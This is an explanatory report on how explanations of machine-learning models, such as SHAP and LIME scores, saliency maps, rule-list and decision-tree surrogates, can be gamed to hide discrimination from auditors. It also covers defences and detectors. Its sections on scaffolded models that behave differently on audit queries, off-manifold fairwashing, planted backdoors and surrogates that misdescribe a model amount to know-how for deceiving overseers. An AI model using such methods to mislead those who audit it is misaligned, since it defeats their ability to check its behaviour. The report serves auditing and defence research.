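# Can Models Be Trained to Game Formal and Rule-Based Explanations?

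## What it means to game an explanation

A bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans often has to explain the model's decisions to its regulator and to the applicants it turns down. In the United States, the reasons a lender discloses must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Interp 9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule for refusing credit. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. European law is vaguer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found no general right to an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, only a mention of one in a recital, which lacks the binding force of the articles.

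People use explanations like these to check whether a model relies on things it should not. Researchers have found many ways to manipulate them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on attacking and defending explanations and related fairness measures.

The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ describing an applicant and returns a decision or a risk score. Each number is a feature, such as income, age or outstanding debt, and real lending data can have hundreds. A protected feature is one that should not influence the decision, such as sex. It can still do so after being deleted from the data, because a permitted feature may be a proxy for it, carrying much of the same information. The bank is the provider, which runs the model and supplies the explanations. The regulator is the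 auditor, which uses the explanations to judge the model.

In an adversarial setting, the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests. A bank that expects a rejected customer to use the explanation to challenge the decision has a reason to supply one that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with a cooperative setting, such as a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, where everybody wants the most helpful explanation.

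An auditor who compares approval rates between groups without looking at explanations can miss a model that applies different criteria to each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Two applicants, identical except for their group, both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

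Importance scores explain a decision by giving each feature a number for how much it contributed. Saliency maps score the pixels of an image. LIME and SHAP, two methods common for tabular data, compute scores by running the model on altered copies of the input and measuring how the output changes. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that the provider offers as a description of the complex one. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree.

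A formal explanation comes with a proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a model holds for every input in a stated region. It might prove, for example, that the model will refuse an applicant with a particular income and debt whatever the other features are. A smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output in this way is called a sufficient reason. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version for text by La Malfa and colleagues, in which the explanation is the smallest subset of words in a sentence that guarantees the model's verdict, such as "positive", under any bounded change to the remaining words.

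### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model's decision depends on. The two are independent. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reflects this by defining an explanation as plausible if it convinces people, even if the explanation is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

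Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

The danger for an audit is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations won't catch this problem, because their ratings measure plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

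That leaves indirect tests. One is to find two models that make the same decisions but receive different explanations, and count any such pair against the explanation method. This assumes that the two models also reason the same way, which is doubtful, since two programs can compute the same answers by different means. Another is to erase the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. Such tests are much better at refuting faithfulness than at confirming it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever pass them strictly, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead. Six years later, the measurement problem is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

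Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision that an importance score could be faithful to.

### Gaming, error and misunderstanding

Gaming an explanation means making it pass a check when what the check is meant to establish is false. Suppose the auditor wants to establish that sex makes no difference to the decision, meaning that changing only the entry for sex does not change $f(x)$ for any applicant $x$. The auditor checks that sex is not among the features with the highest importance scores. The provider has gamed the explanation if it has arranged for sex to be missing from the top scores even though changing only that entry would change the decision for some applicants.

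This definition doesn't require a unique true explanation, so the doubts raised by Bordt and colleagues don't undermine it. It does require a fact about $f$ that is either true or false, and the choice of fact matters. The fact just given holds for a model that ignores sex but uses a proxy for it, so an auditor who cares about proxies needs a different fact.

Explanation methods can also go wrong without any pressure to produce a passing result. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on a breast-cancer dataset, then trained the same classifier on random labels, and found the SHAP explanations of the two hard to tell apart. Ordinary errors like this can make an unbiased model look biased or a biased one look unbiased, whereas gaming moves the explanation only toward a passing result.

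People can also misunderstand a true explanation. Bordt and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that receives age and blood pressure but no information about smoking. If the model used age, an explanation that gives age as the reason for a diagnosis is faithful. But a doctor might conclude that age caused the disease when smoking did, mistaking a statement about the model for one about the patient. Under the definition, this is gaming only if someone arranges the misreading. A provider can do that by picking a true explanation from which the auditor will draw a false conclusion, or by building the model to produce such an explanation. This is the main worry with formal explanations, because the proof rules out plainly false ones.

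### Five routes

An explanation is the output of a program. In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, $g(f, x)$ is the output of the explanation method $g$ for the model $f$ at the input $x$. Someone who wants a different output can change $x$, change $f$, choose another $g$, explain a model other than the one used to make decisions, or exploit the software that computes the explanation.

The security literature divides the field a little differently. Noppel and Wressnegger's (2024) survey, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), sorts attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, adds the training data. This report treats selective choice and software flaws as separate categories because they remain available even when the explanation comes with a proof.

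**Perturbing the input.** Attacks on the input are the most studied. The attacker looks for an $x'$ close to $x$ such that

$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad\text{but}\quad g(f, x') \neq g(f, x).$$

Baniecki and Biecek describe a method by Ghorbani and colleagues in which the attacker moves the input step by step in the direction that changes the explanation, while keeping the total change under a small bound and the predicted class the same. This method needs the model's gradients, but *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack that treats the model as a black box.

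A bank has limited use for this against its own regulator, since the applicants supply the inputs. But many explanation methods also use a reference dataset, which the bank may control. The survey reproduces an attack by Baniecki and colleagues on a model of heart-attack risk. By altering three other features in the data, the attacker could exaggerate or conceal the apparent effect of sex on the model's predictions without changing the column for sex.

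**Changing the model.** A provider can also train the model further, so that its explanations change but its decisions stay nearly the same. Noppel requires the new model to be about as accurate as the old one, or to agree with it on all but a small share $\epsilon$ of inputs, because otherwise routine tests before deployment would expose the change. The provider still has a lot of freedom, because many explanation methods run the model on off-manifold inputs. The model accepts these inputs, but they don't occur in real data. An example is a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can set the model's answers on such inputs freely without altering any real decision. Noppel's attacks plant a backdoor in image classifiers. A small pattern in the picture triggers a prediction and an explanation that the attacker chose, and without the pattern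 the model behaves as usual.

**Choosing which explanation to show.** Sometimes the provider can change nothing and just pick among the available explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one prediction of one model. SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while a method based on the counterfactual tool DiCE ranked the ninth highest. They also counted counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the applicant's features that would have reversed the decision, and found more than 100 for each individual in a German credit dataset. All of these can be accurate. A provider free to choose will leave out the ones that mention something awkward, and the auditor has no principled reason to insist on a different one.

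**Explaining a different model.** The model $f$ makes the decisions, but the provider computes the explanation on a more presentable model $f'$. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a provider that trains a set of unbiased surrogates and, for each decision, explains the surrogate whose output is closest to that of the biased model. This is one form of fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model appear fair. Testing the accuracy of the decisions won't reveal it, because $f$ still makes them. A proof doesn't help by itself either, since a correct theorem about $f'$ can have no bearing on $f$.

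**Exploiting the software.** The program that computes $g(f, x)$ can have flaws. Noppel cites manipulated inputs that work only on a particular numerical backend, the low-level library that does the arithmetic, such as Intel's or Nvidia's. Those attacks target predictions, but he thinks similar attacks on explanations are easy to imagine. For a formal explanation, the software includes the verifier, and an error in it can cause a false statement to be certified.

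### A dishonest provider, or a training run

Each of the five routes suggests a provider with something to hide, but the same result can come about without one. Bordt and colleagues note that explanations shift "even without explicit attacks", as a side effect of ordinary engineering choices. They fitted a linear regression and a random forest to a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet they received different explanations even for a case on which they agreed. A team that trains several equally accurate models and keeps the one with the cleanest-looking explanation has selected for passing the check, possibly without realizing it.

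Training can do the selecting too. Developers sometimes mark which features ought to matter in each training example and penalise the model when its explanation departs from the marks:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \, d\big(g(f, x),\, r\big)$$

Here $r$ is the desired explanation, $d$ measures the distance between two explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Noppel cites work by Chefer and colleagues that uses this approach to make an image classifier rely on the object in the picture instead of the background. He also gives the objective of an attacker who wants to forge a model's explanations without changing its predictions. This objective has the same two terms, one for the predictions and one for the distance to a target explanation.

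The model can lower the penalty in two ways. It can stop using the background, which is what the developers want, or it can keep using it while its parameters change in a way that alters what $g$ returns. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two, and Noppel warns that well-meant guidance may accidentally become manipulation.

Whether an explanation was gamed on purpose seems to matter when an auditor has to decide what to do about it. Noppel and Wressnegger, writing about systems that hide a bias, remark that whether anyone introduced the bias on purpose "is secondary". That seems right when the auditor is only judging one finished model, since the explanation misleads either way. But penalties and disclosure duties work on a dishonest provider, who knows the truth and could supply it. An honest provider whose training run has settled on a gamed solution believes the explanations. Inspecting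 the code may not reveal the problem, because the code contains only a training loop and a sincere attempt to satisfy the check. Enforcing the same check more strictly could even make things worse by adding to the pressure that produced the gaming.

Intent also affects how much an experiment proves. An attack shows that a gamed model exists and that someone who searches for it can find it. It doesn't show that training under a check tends to produce one, because an honest solution may be easier to reach. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both points. Graph neural networks take networks of connected items as input, and the paper studies a type that produces its own explanations along with its predictions. It shows that many of these models can predict as well as possible while their explanations are unrelated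 to how they arrive at the answer. An attacker can plant such explanations to conceal the use of a sensitive attribute, and Azzolin and colleagues found that they also emerge without an attacker.

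## Manipulating feature-importance scores

Importance scores come from either a model's derivatives or its outputs on altered inputs. Both depend on how the model behaves away from real data, where a provider has the most freedom.

### How the scores are computed

A gradient saliency map starts from the model's score for the class it has predicted, say "dog". The method takes the derivative of that score with respect to every input value:

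$$g(f, x) = \nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

A large derivative means the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Several methods build on this idea. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages each pixel's derivative along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-zero image, to the real image. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values.

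LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. To explain a decision about one applicant, LIME makes many copies of the applicant's record with random noise added to each feature, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

SHAP removes features instead of adding noise to them. It keeps the applicant's values for some set of features $S$, fills in the rest from a background dataset, and records the model's average output, $v(S)$. The score of feature $i$ is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

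$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula gives the change in output when the applicant's true value for $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

### Moving the map by changing the input

The geometric account of these attacks dates from 2019. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, looked for small changes to an image that would leave the model's output nearly constant but produce any saliency map the attacker wanted. Starting from the image $x$, they used gradient descent to find an $x'$ that minimises

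$$\|g(f, x') - r\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $r$ is the target map and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the output gets. One obstacle was that most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Changing a gradient by gradient descent takes second derivatives, and those of a ReLU are zero. The researchers therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus units, a smooth approximation, and tested the finished image on the original network.

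They attacked six explanation methods, each on 100 random images from the photo collection ImageNet. The new maps closely matched the targets. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog was made to look like the map for a picture of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

Curvature explains this. All inputs with the same output as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The attack moves along this surface, so the map can only change a lot over a short distance if the surface bends sharply. For example, moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1, but by less than a tenth of a degree if the radius is 100.

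Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for softplus networks, with the gradient scaled to length one:

$$\|g(f, x) - g(f, x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, D(x, x') \le \beta C\, D(x, x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $D$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely softplus follows the ReLU. When $\beta$ is high, the kinks are nearly sharp and the bound is very loose. $D$ can also be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two images that look identical may have very different maps.

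The bound suggests a defence in which the map is computed on a copy of the network with softplus units and $\beta$ around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and it held up much better than the unsmoothed methods even when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but took more computation. One drawback of the softplus defence is that its map describes a slightly different function from the one making the decisions.

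Ordinary gradient maps remain vulnerable. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compared a new explanation method with five standard ones under a targeted attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. In a picture of a goldfish, only the new method kept the evidence for the goldfish.

### Changing the model where there is no data

A provider can leave the input alone and change the model instead. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example with a bank that scores applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient exposes the discrimination immediately. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. But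 the gradient changes enormously:

| Feature | Original model | Manipulated model | Either model, projected onto the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.09 |
| Taxes paid | 0 | −1,000 | 0.03 |

Gender now looks negligible compared with the two financial features. But changing only an applicant's recorded gender affects the decision exactly as much as before, so the bank has gamed the explanation.

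The example works because real applicants all lie on a plane inside the three-dimensional space of possible inputs. Training and testing fix the model's behaviour only on that plane, but the gradient also measures how the output changes when an input moves off it. Anders and colleagues proved a general version for data that vary in $k$ independent ways inside a space of $d$ features. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it on all the data and whose gradient map matches an arbitrary target with a mean squared error of at most $k/d$, after rescaling. If 3,000 pixel values vary in only 30 independent ways, the error is at most 0.01. The bound is much looser for a table with few redundant columns, which is why the bank had to add one.

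They also tested the idea on neural networks trained on three standard image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. They trained each network further until its maps showed the number 42, whatever the picture. The maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

LIME and SHAP are exposed in a more direct way, because they run the model on off-manifold inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, plotted real records alongside LIME's altered copies and found that the two were easy to tell apart. So they trained a detector, a random forest with 100 trees, to do it automatically. Their "scaffolded" model consults the detector before each answer:

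$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The biased model $f$ decides real cases, and the harmless model $\psi$ answers the explanation method's queries.

The researchers made $f$ as blatantly discriminatory as possible by having it use only the protected feature. They had $\psi$ use a decoy feature unrelated to the protected one. They tested the attack on 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities labelled by violent crime rate, and 1,000 German loan applicants.

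| Dataset | Protected feature | Cases where LIME ranked the decoy first | Cases where SHAP no longer ranked the protected feature first | Agreement with $f$ in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

When the attack targeted LIME, the scaffolded model agreed with $f$ on every held-out case. Fooling SHAP was harder because its altered inputs look more like real data. The detector sometimes misclassified a real person as a query, so the scaffolded model failed to return the biased decision in 9 to 25% of cases. With two decoys instead of one, the attack on SHAP succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread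 them over several features.

The provider also has to anticipate the auditor's method. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

### Keeping the scores close to the data

One response is to stop the scores from depending on off-manifold behaviour. Anders and colleagues did this by projecting each gradient map onto the directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this makes the two models' explanations identical (last column of the first table). With images, the directions have to be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR10. The researchers described doing this for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

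A different repair for SHAP is to change how it fills in missing features. Standard SHAP takes them from the background data regardless of the applicant's other features, so it can give a 19-year-old thirty years of employment. A conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the conditional version can give a score to one that the model ignores, so a nonzero score for sex no longer proves that the model uses it.

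The conditional version isn't safe either. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) defines robustness as follows. There must be a constant $T$ such that, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$\max_x |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad |v_1(S) - v_2(S)| \le T\epsilon$$

for every $S$, where $p(x)$ measures how common an input is. In other words, large changes to the model on very rare inputs should barely affect the scores. Conditional SHAP fails this test. If an applicant has an unusual combination of features, the average runs over other unusual people, and those are the cases where the provider could change the model almost unnoticed. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposed restricting the calculation to a region around the data, so that changes outside the region have little effect.

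An auditor can also look for the scaffolding. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses anomaly detection to find answers that are unusual given the input, and then to improve the explanation. The method mitigated the attack on several real datasets, with more success for SHAP than for LIME. But it needs a supply of realistic records, which may be expensive to collect, and the paper doesn't cover a provider who uses the attack only some of the time.

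### Making explanations stable

Most other defences aim for stability, so that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the explanation. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained smoother networks by combining softplus units, weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a penalty on the network's second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between explanations before and after adding noise to the image rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. The noise was random, though, so these figures don't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst change.

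In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), Tang, Liu and colleagues did test against such a search. Their method, ATEX, trains the model to give the same answer when an input moves at right angles to its explanation, which indirectly keeps the explanation stable. On FashionMNIST, they attacked the 50 most important pixels in each image. At the largest attack size, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 with softplus smoothing alone. The ATEX model's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% for the version trained for the smallest attack. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) aims to keep the ranking of the features stable, rather than their exact scores.

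*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training a network to resist attacks on its predictions makes its saliency maps sharper but sometimes brittle. To correct the brittleness, the paper adds a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps.

Certified methods go further and prove a limit on what an attacker can do. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a saliency map as a set of pixel labels. It adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common label for each pixel. A certified pixel keeps its label under any change to the image smaller than a computed radius.

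*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves that if an attacker flips a prediction by changing at most $T$ words, some minimum number of the changed words must appear among the $e$ highest-scoring words. The method applies to models that take a majority vote over many random subsets of the input, such as a text classifier that is given a different 20% of the words each time. A word's importance is proportional to how often the subsets containing it vote for the winning label. The attacker can only change the votes of subsets that contain a changed word, so those words tend to gain importance when the prediction flips.

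In a test with planted trigger words in film reviews, the top five words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for ordinary Shapley values. The certificate covers attacks that change the prediction and are meant to hide the cause, but not attacks that change only the explanation, which earlier certificates address.

Both certificates take the model as given and limit what someone can achieve by changing the input. This helps a bank worried about an applicant who manipulates a record to make a fair decision look discriminatory, but it doesn't protect an auditor from a bank that manipulates the model. The manipulated loan model's score, for example, is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every applicant and the surface of equal scores has no curvature. Its explanation is therefore perfectly stable, yet it hides the discrimination for every applicant.

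### Attacks and defences since 2025

Recent tests suggest that changes to the model or the reference data are the bigger threat for tabular data. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried six published attacks on datasets of phishing sites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shops. In each dataset, they chose one feature to treat as protected, such as whether a website uses HTTPS.

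The four attacks meant to hide that feature all worked, and one of them, scaffolding, succeeded on every dataset and type of model. Another, which trains the model further against LIME, cut the feature's average LIME score on the intrusion data from 0.35 to 0.14, but the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 82 to 77.

The two attacks that perturb individual inputs mostly failed. One barely changed the feature rankings. The other succeeded on 8% of samples in the shop data and on none in the other three datasets, although its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5%. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild that attack without the original code, so their reconstruction may explain part of the gap. They found reliable defences against only two of the six attacks, scaffolding and one in which the provider cherry-picks SHAP's background data. To defend against the second, the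 auditor compares the provider's background data with a random sample from the original training set, which requires access to that set.

Researchers continue to propose explanation methods that they say resist manipulation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated the scaffolding experiment on the same three datasets and describes its method as invulnerable to attacks that mask important features. But the models in the test were built to fool SHAP and LIME. In 2019, a model built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, so the test doesn't show how the new method would fare against a provider who knew the auditor would use it.

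## Rule lists and decision trees that misdescribe a hidden model

A set of importance scores leaves the auditor to guess how the features combine into a decision. A surrogate looks more informative because it gives a whole procedure. A bank might offer this rule list as a description of its loan model:

1. If the applicant has defaulted before, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is above $40,000, approve.
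3. Otherwise, if debt is below $2,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The reader goes down the list until a rule applies, and the last line covers everyone left over. The list is easy to follow, and sex appears in none of its rules. But a separate program makes the decisions. The bank fitted the list to that program's decisions on some group of people, and the fidelity it reports is the share of that group for whom the list and the program agree.

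A model can discriminate even when its surrogate has high fidelity, because the discrimination may occur in the few cases where they disagree. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, and the surrogate for its model approves half the men and half the women. The model makes the same decisions, except that it accepts 50 men whom the surrogate refuses and refuses 50 women whom the surrogate accepts.

| | Model approves | Surrogate approves |
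|---|---|---|
| 500 men | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) |
| 500 women | 200 (40%) | 250 (50%) |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 90% and approves men and women at the same rate, while the model's approval rates for men and women differ by 20 percentage points. In general, if two groups are the same size and the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share $\delta$ of people, it can misstate the gap between the groups' approval rates by up to $2\delta$.

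### LaundryML

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to find such surrogates automatically. They imagine a company facing a "suing group", a set of people who complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. The company's algorithm, LaundryML, needs only the model's decisions on these people. It gives each candidate rule list a score, where lower is better:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

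Disagreement is one minus fidelity, and unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. $K$ is the number of rules, so $\lambda$ penalises long lists. The weight $\beta$ sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a fairer appearance. For example, an honest list might have 5% disagreement and unfairness of 0.13, while a flattering list of the same length has 9% disagreement and unfairness of 0.06. Leaving out the length penalty, the honest list has the lower, better score at $\beta = 0.1$ (0.058 against 0.087), but the flattering list scores better at $\beta = 0.5$ (0.075 against 0.090).

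LaundryML uses CORELS, an existing search algorithm for rule lists, to find the best-scoring list. It then searches again without one of that list's conditions, and repeats this until it has a collection of good lists. The company publishes whichever list it prefers.

The researchers tested this on census records of 32,561 Americans, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and on 6,167 of the Florida criminal records. Both hidden models were random forests. For each dataset, they ran 12 settings of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and enumerated 50 lists per setting. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

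| Dataset (protected feature) | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida records (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Gender was the second most influential feature in the census model and the least influential in its surrogate. Race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who ran FairML on the published list would have found little to object to, even though the list's predictions differed from the model's in a quarter of cases on the Florida data.

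Explaining a single decision is even easier, since the surrogate only has to match the model on one person. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions and whose neighbourhoods in the data showed a gap above 0.05. For each person, they looked for a rule list that gave the same outcome but treated that person's neighbours more equally. With $\beta = 0.9$, they found one for everyone, and the lists for the women all had no gap.

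### Trying the surrogate on new people

Fidelity was slightly lower on people outside the suing group, so an auditor could test the surrogate on a second group unknown to the company. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this test would miss most manipulated surrogates. They used four datasets, four types of hidden model and four definitions of unfairness. Their main results are for surrogates that use logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, though they also tested rule lists and decision trees.

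Surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness had fidelities above 92% on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 90% on Taiwanese credit-card data and 81% on the Florida records. These fidelities were only slightly below those of surrogates fitted without a fairness constraint, and were about as high for people the company had not seen. The credit-card figure is weak evidence because those models had approval gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03. On the Florida records, where the gaps were 0.24 to 0.28, hiding half of the gap reduced fidelity more.

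The good performance on new people is unsurprising, because finding a fair-looking surrogate is the same problem as training a fair classifier with the hidden model's decisions as the labels. Any technique that makes fair classifiers generalise will also help the company.

A company that replaces its model could often keep using the old surrogate as its explanation. On the census data, one surrogate built for a neural network had 95% fidelity to it and 93 to 95% fidelity to three other types of model trained for the same task. To measure how far a company could understate its model's unfairness, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If even the fairest of them is nearly as unfair as the model, fairwashing isn't possible at that fidelity. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida records.

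### Comparing errors between groups

To make the groups look equal in the example with 1,000 applicants, the surrogate has to err against men and in favour of women. Of the people the model approves, the surrogate approves 250 of the 300 men (83%) and all 200 women. Of the people the model refuses, it approves none of the men and 50 of the 300 women (17%).

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector based on this pattern. It computes the surrogate's error rates for each group, using the model's decisions as the right answers, and reports fairwashing if the two sets of rates diverge by more than a threshold. The auditor needs the decisions the complainants received, their group membership and the ability to query the surrogate, but no access to the hidden model.

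Overall fidelity can't do this job, and neither can a simple comparison of the two gaps, because an honest surrogate usually understates unfairness as well. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share $T$ of the people whom the model approves and a share $F$ of those whom the model refuses. Its gap is then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} = (T - F)\cdot \text{gap}_{\text{model}}$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16 even if no one intends it. Shamsabadi and colleagues count any understatement of the gap as fairwashing, and conclude that no one can eliminate it entirely while the model itself is unfair. Their detector is meant to distinguish deliberate fairwashing from accidental fairwashing.

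In tests on three datasets, the divergence rose as the surrogates became more deceptive. For a decision tree describing a random forest on the Florida records, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. The researchers also modeled a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest surrogate that will pass. For one model with a true gap of 0.214, a surrogate with no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. With the threshold lowered to 0.1, the company had to show a gap of at least 0.107, half the real one. The threshold has to be just above the divergence of an honest surrogate, which an auditor who has seen only the company's surrogate may not know.

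An auditor who has the complainants' decisions and group membership can calculate the model's approval gap directly, without FRAUD-Detect. The company's surrogate was supposed to show where that gap comes from, and FRAUD-Detect gives the auditor a reason to distrust that explanation.

### Pushing a question down the tree

A provider can also mislead with a surrogate that is entirely accurate. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, consider a regulator who requires a decision tree and limits its depth to keep it readable. They proved that blatant discrimination can be absent from the tree's first questions, though they had expected it to show up there.

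Their example is a bank that lends only to elves with a salary above 10 coins and never to ogres. The provider fits the tree to these ten creatures:

| | High salary | Low salary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 elves | 3, all approved | 3, all refused |
| 4 ogres | 2, all refused | 2, all refused |

CART, a standard algorithm for building trees, chooses the question that sorts the creatures into the purest groups. It measures a group's impurity with the Gini index, $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share approved. This is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 if the group is evenly divided. A question's score is the average impurity of the resulting groups, weighted by their size, and the lowest score wins:

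$$\text{salary: } \tfrac{5}{10}(0.48) + \tfrac{5}{10}(0) = 0.24 \qquad \text{species: } \tfrac{6}{10}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{10}(0) = 0.30$$

So the tree asks about salary first:

```
Salary above 10 coins?
├── no:  refuse
└── yes: Elf?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  refuse
```

This tree has a fidelity of 100% and reveals the discrimination in its second question. If the regulator allows only one question, the tree loses the species question and approves everyone with a high salary, since most of them got loans. Its fidelity is then 80%, and it approves half of the elves and half of the ogres. The hidden model also approves half of the elves, but it approves no ogres.

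Wilhelm and Zweig proved that when the features are independent and the model requires a favourable value on every one, the feature whose favourable value is rarest comes first in the order. Here 50% of the creatures have a high salary and 60% are elves, so salary comes before species. A provider who chooses the sample can therefore push species to the bottom by including few ogres.

Fixing the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the provider can instead make every other condition in the model harder to meet than being an elf. If ogres make up a share $x$ of the sample and there are $k$ conditions, the bank can keep the species question in last place while approving up to $(1-x)^k$ of the applicants. With 20% ogres and four conditions, the limit is about 41%.

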